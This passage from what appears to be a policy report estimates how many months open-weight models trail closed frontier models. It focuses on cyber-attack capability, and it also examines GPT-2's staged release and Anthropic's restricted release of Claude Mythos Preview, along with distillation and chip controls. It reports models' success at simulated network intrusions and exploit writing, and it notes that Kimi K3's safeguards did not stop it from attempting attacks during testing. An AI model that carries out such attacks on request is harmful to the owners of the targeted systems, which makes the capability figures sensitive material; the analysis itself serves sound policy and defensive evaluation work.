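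AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. The ranges also have no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI did not optimize its setup for the open models, so both lags may be slightly too long. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed the frontier by six to ten months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the shorter AISI figure. It places the model level with Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, in cyber ability and with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, in overall ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer estimate for GLM-5.3, placing it level with closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index.

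| Source and date | What it tested | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | Best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May | Best at each date | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | First to cross each threshold | 4–6 months |
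| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | First to cross each threshold | 8–10 months |
| AISI, internal tests in 2025 | Cyber tasks | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
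| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Agent tasks | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | 4.8 months; 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General index | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimates of the lag in cyber capabilities fell between 2025 and July 2026, and Cloutier and colleagues think catch-up time has halved with each era. But the WeirdML team found that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues also describe a cycle that could explain both findings, in which a closed developer pulls ahead with an advance and others then work out how it was done. If so, the measured lag depends on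 the stage of the cycle. AISI warns that its July figures don't predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large jumps in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### Why the estimates differ

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many people tested the same model, with the same release date, and their estimates of its lag range from two months at most to nearly seven. Z.ai's own account places its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implies the two-month figure. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index and puts the lag at 3.4 months. AISI and CAISI found a lag of four months on cyber tasks, CAISI found six months on overall ability, and AISI found nearly seven on simulated attacks.

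Some of the difference comes from the length of the tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a 32-step task in 19% of its attempts. A slightly weaker model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it in only 3%, even though the two would look similar on short tasks. Real models can retry a failed step, so the effect is milder in practice, but it helps explain why the open models do worse on ranges. AISI could not tell whether they stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan.

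Some tests are too easy to show a lag. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5% on one set of school mathematics problems in CAISI's assessment, but 42% and 80% on the private program-rewriting test.

The lag can disappear when it is measured on a single favourable test. GLM-5.3 reportedly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security problems, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

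Kimi K3's lag varies even more across measures. Raschka estimates that it is 95 days behind on general ability, and it may score above Fable 5 on the combined test of Cloutier and colleagues, though they prefer Fable for their own daily work. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it far behind at hacking. On AISI's 32-step network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never built an exploit that could run arbitrary code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

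Long cyber tasks are the most relevant measure for a restriction on hacking ability, and they suggest a lag of six or seven months. That estimate compares skill but not price. AISI calculated that a full-length attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help when a model succeeds occasionally, but not when there is a step it can never complete. Kimi K3, for example, finished the whole 32-step attack in one run out of ten.

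Few of these measurements provide much evidence about dangerous abilities outside cyber. The nonprofit SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind on both biology and cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

### Where the clock starts

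Most of these lags are measured from the day a closed model went on public sale. The window starts at the model's first restricted use, which can be earlier, and the company has the model before that. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the scores privately first. Epoch AI can rank only models with enough public test results, and gives this as one reason why its four-month estimate may be too low.

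For the Mythos models, the measured lag depends heavily on the starting date. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026. Selected partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April, the public got Fable 5 on 9 June, and GLM-5.3's weights came out around the end of August. If GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, which is debatable, the lag was about six and a half months from the end of training, just under five from restricted use, and under three from public release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, measure from the restricted announcement. They wrote for Anthropic in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

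The middle figure is the one that counts for outside defenders, because they can't repair anything with a model they aren't yet allowed to use. Those private months help only if the developer uses them to find flaws itself or warns people what is coming.

### A window of one to two years

None of the recent measurements supports the common assumption in policy debates that a restriction gains one to two years. The longest estimate in the table is ten months, and the cyber estimates from 2026 are all seven months or less.

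The assumption was more reasonable a few years ago. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by at most 14. If catch-up time has halved with each era, as Cloutier and colleagues think, catching up took about a year and a half in the first era. Companies also used to wait longer to release finished models. GPT-4 was complete 218 days before its release, compared with an assumed 114 days between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5.

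Adding those 114 days to the eight to ten months measured on private benchmarks still gives a lag of about a year, but that total includes the time when only the developer had the model. The lag is also about a year for people who will only run a model on their home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year or less. Serious attackers can rent larger machines, so they don't have to wait for models that small.

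In the simple model with quick repair (r = 0.10), a four-month window cuts total harm by 33% and a seven-month window by 50%, while one year would cut it by 70% and two years by 91%. A defender who plans for the longer window will have much of the work unfinished when the shorter one closes. This error is especially harmful for repairs that take more than six months, because none would be ready in time.

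### Distillation and vetted access

Vetted access decides who gets the model first, and it could also lengthen the lag if rivals catch up mainly by learning from a closed model's outputs. Those rivals cannot start until they can collect the outputs, so each month of vetted access delays them by up to a month. Vetted access does not slow rivals that mainly make the same advances themselves.

Some evidence points to copying. Chinese developers keep fairly close to the frontier with far less computing power, and Anthropic has reported large-scale attempts to distill its models. Cloutier and colleagues expect rivals to work out any closed developer's methods eventually, and think distillation speeds this up. Imitation might also explain open models' weaker results on private tests, though training on public test questions would produce the same pattern.

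Kimi K3's results hint that withholding outputs works. The model came much closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. Closed models answer ordinary questions freely but refuse or divert many requests for attacks, so a model trained on their outputs would see many general examples and few exploits. But the gap could also exist because cyber tests are longer and harder to train for. GLM-5.2 also shows the opposite pattern, since CAISI found it closer to the frontier in cyber than overall.

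GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence on the other side. Its large gain in exploitation over GLM-5.2 took about two months, while only vetted partners could use a Mythos-class model without cyber safeguards. Z.ai launched it in mid-August, nine or ten weeks after Fable 5's release, which left very little time to gather outputs, train on them and test the result. Z.ai could have learned from other closed models already on sale, including GPT-5.5. Still, denying rivals the best cyber outputs evidently did not stop one of them from making a large advance within five months. It may have slowed Z.ai somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much, and it would be unwise to count on more than a few extra weeks.

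### Chip controls

Limits on computing power apply before there are any weights to publish. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can reduce these risks only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious candidate, since the strongest open models come from Chinese companies and most of the best chips are American designs.

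Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). This gap can support arguments for or against restrictions. Chinese developers are months rather than years behind despite a tenfold disadvantage, so increasing it somewhat might not delay them much more. But they might be even closer if they could buy chips freely, and there is no comparable group of unrestricted Chinese companies to check against.

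The controls did not stop Chinese developers from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that month that Moonshot would expect the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to rented chips abroad.

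A longer interval between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before. If record-setting open models arrive every T months, and each is L months behind at release, the average lag is L + T/2. Lengthening the interval from six months to twelve would therefore add three months. Three months is an upper estimate for the effect of Moonshot's delay alone, since Z.ai, DeepSeek or anyone else could publish a better model in between. The estimate would be too low if the lack of chips also made each new model weaker. The rule is only weeks old, and the models in Raschka's December count came out before it could have had much effect.

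American open-weight models limit what chip controls could achieve. On Raschka's count, if every Chinese model disappeared, the best remaining one would be Amazon's Ergo, and the general lag on 3 December would rise from 93 days to 177, a substantial gain of about three months. But US chip controls don't apply to Amazon's training in the United States, so a government that wanted a window longer than about six months would also have to restrict American open-weight releases.

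## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and held back the full version until November. That restriction ended seven years ago and left a detailed record, while the restrictions of 2026 are too recent for their results to be known.

OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about one five-hundredth as many as GLM-5.3. It could continue a few lines of text for a page or more. When OpenAI's researchers gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news report with a made-up biologist from the University of La Paz.

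OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. People already did all of this by hand or with simple tools, but OpenAI was concerned that a model like GPT-2 would make it much cheaper.

### Four steps in nine months

In February, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the training data, the training code and the larger models. It said it would discuss the strategy publicly in six months, but did not promise any further release. OpenAI began to call the process a "staged release" only in May, when it published the second version.

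| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Let researchers experiment while limiting who could copy the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Much less open to misuse than the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Six months of research with partners on misuse and benefits |
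| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Little more convincing than the previous version, no strong evidence of misuse, and useful for research on detection |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and both sets of figures are still in use.)

OpenAI knew from the start that other researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications. By May, it was treating other people's ability to train similar models as a reason to publish. The evidence in August was mixed. OpenAI wrote that research on how convincing readers found synthetic text had made it more cautious, but it published the half-size model. It warned that a partner's findings, or misuse of the new version, could still change its plan for releasing the full model.

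By November, withholding the full model protected less because others had published larger ones. OpenAI said it had kept to its original plan so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews, adds that a senior OpenAI employee admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release it.

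### Research during the delay

From May, OpenAI shared the two largest versions with selected outside researchers, under a licence that barred them from passing the models on. By August it had named four partner groups. The University of Oregon studied bias in the model's output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning made the output harder to detect. The other two groups worked more directly on misuse.

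At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. The methods appendix to *All the News that’s Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes the first stage, on 24 July 2019. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and assigned 125 to each of four versions of a story about North Korea. One was the original New York Times article, and GPT-2 wrote the other three from two-sentence prompts.

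OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. If both percentages come from groups of 125 people, the margin of error on the 11-point gap is about 10 points, so the true gap could be from about 1 to 21 points.

The Cornell team also compared model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. But the team surveyed people about each model on a different date, so differences between participants may explain some of the change. The score also doesn't measure how many attempts it took to get a usable article, which matters more to someone trying to produce propaganda cheaply.

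The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models generated propaganda for each. Automated detectors were not very accurate on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that an extremist group could use GPT-2 this way, but not whether any group wanted to.

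OpenAI built its own detector by fine-tuning an existing language model, RoBERTa, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web text. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. In August the company had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 95 machine-written articles but also 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of the articles it flags are human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags nearly all of the machine-written articles and only about ten human-written ones.

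OpenAI also looked for misuse in practice. By November it had seen some people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Until late August, the public versions had less than a quarter of the full model's parameters, so most of the search covered weaker models than the one OpenAI was worried about.

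This work was useful, but there was little of it and it started late. Cornell's first survey took place 29 days before two students published a rough equivalent of the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI did not announce the credibility score for its own full model until November.

Many researchers objected that they had no access. Rowan Zellers, who led a rival project, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was leaving researchers unable to study such models before adversaries built better ones. OpenAI helped outsiders somewhat by publishing about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, later suggested that a neutral board should decide who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results.

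### The copies

Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, started work in April on Grover, a set of GPT-2-like models designed to write fake news, and announced it in late May. They published their training code, a detector and the smaller models. Researchers could get the largest model by email after Zellers looked up their names online, a much weaker check than OpenAI's partnership agreements.

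In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and estimated that the computing power was worth about $43,000. Google had provided most of it free through a programme for researchers, and he spent €600–800 of his own money. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had released was "basically 80% of what you need".

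Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, and two of GPT-2's authors called Leahy to explain their concerns about disinformation. They weakened some of his arguments but didn't change his mind. Buck Shlegeris, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's safety concerns before someone built a dangerous model. Leahy agreed and kept his copy private.

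According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a collection of extracts from Leahy's posts, his decision had no direct effect on security because his copy was weaker than even the smallest model OpenAI had published. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right and mainly needed more training data. The episode shows that OpenAI could sometimes persuade a stranger to cooperate, but in this case only because Leahy had announced his plan and invited objections.

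On 22 August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* reports that neither student had worked on language modelling before. They argued that withholding the model gave little protection because so many people could replicate it, and that defenders needed such models to detect synthetic text. On standard tests, their copy was generally slightly worse than OpenAI's full model and better than the 774-million-parameter version.

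Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that let users specify the style of its output, including that of a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, so CTRL was arguably more dangerous than the model OpenAI was still withholding. The Grover team released its largest model the same month.

OpenAI's restriction therefore kept a comparable model off the internet for just over six months after the announcement. Shevlane puts the delay at four to seven months, depending on which model counts as comparable, and calls the staged release a partial success.

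Many more groups could build a model like GPT-2 than published one. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company committed to open source, held back its larger model until OpenAI released one. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated. Nvidia published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but withheld the weights, a decision an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Shevlane thinks companies found it easier to cooperate because their managers could block a release, whereas nobody had that power over researchers across hundreds of universities.

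Companies that sold computing power had the opposite incentive. Google supplied free computing for projects by Leahy, Zellers, and the Brown students Gokaslan and Cohen, and Salesforce also thanked Google staff. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted to show off how well its chips trained large models, but asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly.

AVID's *GPT-2 Model Replication* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI flaws, treats the Brown project as proof that a skilled bad actor could have copied GPT-2. That seems right for a government or a well-funded group, although no evidence has emerged that one did. An amateur would have needed free computing, as the students did, or a lot of money.

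### What a copy cost

Gokaslan and colleagues valued the computing for one training run at about $50,000. They trained ten versions, using about $500,000 worth of computing in all, and the first version turned out to be the best. Gokaslan later estimated that someone could train such a model for under $10,000 by training more slowly, over more than a month.

Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), calculated this from 32 of Google's chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In January 2026, Karpathy trained a model in about three hours for $73, and it scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on a combination of 22 tests. The cost fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In his write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy credits better chips, software, training methods and data.

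The latest record listed by RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, is 1.65 hours, dated 14 March 2026. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, roughly a thousandth of the original cost. These figures cover one successful run with a published recipe and leave out the experiments needed to develop the recipe.

Shared code, public data and free computing, all available within months, did much more than falling prices to let others copy GPT-2 so soon. If costs fell 2.5-fold a year, they would only have halved between February and November 2019. GPT-2 is a poor guide to how quickly rivals can copy a model today, because OpenAI had published its method and part of its code, and two students could do the rest. A developer trying to match a closed model in 2026 usually has less information and needs far more computing power, but also has a much larger industry to draw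 on.

### Alarm, publicity or rehearsal

Most academic specialists in language processing reacted badly to the February announcement. Howard (2019) reported the next day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that they complained the model was nothing special and OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract attention.

Both sides could cite the test results. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 17.5, slightly better than the previous record of 18.3. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its last word, perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. Critics who called GPT-2 an ordinary step forward were right about the method, which was mostly a larger version of existing work. But its ability to keep a long text coherent was new, and that ability worried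 OpenAI.

The absence of known misuse by November supports the view that the alarm was excessive. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay in which Clark, who had since co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision. Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where someone may be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right. The comparison is a fair defence of OpenAI's general concern, but it also implies that GPT-2 was too early a model to restrict on those grounds.

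The accusation of publicity-seeking is harder to settle. Some researchers were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before they could. The secrecy also gave GPT-2 a mystique that, by Leahy's account, made copying it more attractive, so the announcement may have shortened the delay before others replicated the model. Yet a senior employee told Shevlane that staff had expected a miserable reception. Shevlane also points out that it is hard for a company to say its model poses new dangers without implying that the model is an impressive advance. Any developer that publicly explains a restriction will therefore seem to be boasting, whatever its motives.

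OpenAI's staff saw the decision partly as a rehearsal. One told Shevlane that if researchers didn't start changing their publication habits while it seemed like a joke, they wouldn't be ready when it mattered. In August, OpenAI concluded that the staged release and the research partnerships had helped it anticipate malicious uses of GPT-2 and were worth repeating, MIT Technology Review reported.

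Of the three readings, the evidence best supports seeing the release as a rehearsal, because several companies changed their behaviour even though they doubted the danger. Afterwards, though, developers mostly sold access to a closed model with safeguards or published the weights outright, rather than releasing a series of ever-larger versions. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that researchers still disagreed about staged release, and gave an example of how it could fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

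### Why the absence of harm proves little

No disaster followed the staged release, but we can't tell from the record whether the delay prevented one or none was coming. In the worked model, if attackers can do little damage with a new capability, total harm is close to zero regardless of the length of the window or the speed of repair.

For example, suppose that releasing GPT-2 at once would have caused 0.1 serious incidents on average, and that the delay halved that number. The chance of seeing no incidents would have been 90% without the delay and 95% with it, a small difference even though the delay halved the expected harm.

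A second difficulty is that completed staged releases will tend to look harmless in hindsight, because a staged release that works as intended reaches its final stage only when the danger looks small. OpenAI released each larger version of GPT-2 partly because it had seen little misuse of the previous one, and said that it might have stopped otherwise.

It is also unclear what defenders could have repaired, since fake news, like voice imitation, exploits people's trust. Over the nine months, researchers learned more about the risk and built an imperfect detector, which might have reduced some harm if many propagandists had adopted GPT-2, but they produced nothing comparable to a software fix. Even if GPT-2 had been dangerous, its staged release would have tested a delay with a low repair rate.

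### The comparison in 2026

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, many commentators recalled GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argued that the new decision had much firmer evidence behind it, because Mythos had already found serious flaws in widely used software. The article quoted the engineer Chip Huyen, who had said in 2019 that GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but that the approach might set a useful precedent.

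*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, was more sceptical. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in both cases, and noted that people had greeted GPT-2's successors with enthusiasm.

In June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that Jack Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who had all moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had co-written the 2019 GPT-2 announcement.

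The two cases do involve some of the same people, and a company preparing to sell a model benefits if the model is thought to be powerful. But Marcus also treated the lack of a catastrophe after two months as evidence that the warning was hype. That inference fails here for the same reason it fails for GPT-2: a successful restriction would also produce two quiet months. Outsiders can check Anthropic's warning more directly. In 2019 they had to guess how propagandists would behave, whereas OpenBSD's maintainers could examine the flaw Mythos Preview had found, confirm that it was real and fix it.

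## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview, which gave Anthropic's warning about the model outside support that OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 lacked.

### What the model could do

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which require breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Before April 2025, no model could complete exercises at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network attack that AISI later used to measure the lag of open-weight models. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

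AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The model was still making progress at the cap, so an attacker with more money could probably have gone further. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

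Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which is modelled on an industrial site. It got stuck among the site's ordinary computers before reaching the industrial equipment. AISI also tested a newer version of the model, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Whether another model has "caught up with Mythos Preview" therefore depends partly on which version it is compared with.

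Anthropic's own comparison, which Willison reproduced, shows a much bigger jump in writing exploits. The company tested its models on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, explains why the company withheld the model from general release. Over the previous few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, and it did not yet have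 safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs.

For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and it doesn't reveal the document's contents. Anthropic can later publish the document to prove that it knew about the flaw when it published the hash.

The announcement named eleven outside partners. Seven are large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom) and two are security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and Anthropic expected partners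 to share what they learned as far as they could. The company promised a public report within 90 days, by 6 July.

Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can use the credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay volunteer maintainers to review those patches.

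The terms set no end date and no target for repairs. Anthropic's only stated condition for a wider release was better safeguards, so the restriction could end as soon as those were ready, however many flaws remained. Commey instead proposes milestones such as tested fixes and protected systems.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that on 2 June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The new group covered power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors mostly missing from the first group. Many of these organisations maintain code that numerous others depend on, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By then the first partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.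 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

### The models that followed

OpenAI had already caught up by some measures. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on AISI's expert tasks in that comparison, and that the difference between the two models was within the margin of error. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had scored 52.4%.

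GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so its release did not end the window, but Anthropic had lost sole control of the capability about three weeks after announcing it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* concludes that if these gains come from general progress in reasoning and coding, hacking ability may rise even in models that nobody has optimised for it.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to CAISI (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried, and described the model as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work at roughly half the running cost. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Mythos Preview at hacking, averaging 11 steps on The Last Ones, half as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

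Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July, came closer. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them under a custom licence. According to UK AISI and CAISI, the model completed The Last Ones once, after four publicly released closed models had already done so. Its average of 17 steps was about level with Opus 4.6 and well below Mythos Preview's 22. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

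GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August, is the first open-weight model with a good claim to have closed the window. The table combines scores from the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, with the comparison to Mythos 5 that Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. CyberGym measures whether a model can find and confirm flaws, and the other two tests measure whether it can exploit them.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
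|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours (of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but completed only about half as many exploitation tasks. CyberGym also distinguishes poorly between these models, since even GLM-5.2 scored within seven points of Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 probably trails Mythos Preview by a little less, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

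Whether the window closed in August therefore depends on how much weight exploitation is given. Anthropic's researchers wrote in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. But Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3 was level with closed models from six or seven months earlier, which would mean it was still behind Mythos Preview, announced in April.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

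Z.ai also restricted GLM-5.3. It said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards. Selected partners would get access first, and only verified users would get the most sensitive cyber functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying an open release before.

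Z.ai's restriction on GLM-5.3 was looser than Anthropic's on Claude Mythos Preview. While the release of the weights was still pending, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed the model as available through Z.ai's subscriptions, which start at $18 a month.

Z.ai also announced Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work. The company argued that a few providers of closed models shouldn't control advanced defensive tools, and that small security teams need them too. Wagner called the plan a kind of Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics". On launch day, Z.ai opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly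 as good at hacking* adds that Z.ai rated over 1,000 of them as critical or high severity.

Two weeks is too short to repair much. In the worked model, even quick repair (r = 0.10) would cut total harm by less than 5% in that time, and if fixes take two months to reach users, none would reach them before the weights were released. Better safeguards could also do little after release because, as Z.ai acknowledged, it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

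Z.ai's search before the announcement probably helped defenders more than the two-week delay did, because Z.ai had already found the flaws in the ledger when the delay began. The announcement also gave everyone else a date to prepare for. A developer committed to open weights can search longer before an announcement and delay release longer after it, but it can't reserve the most dangerous functions for vetted users indefinitely, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

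### The window in days

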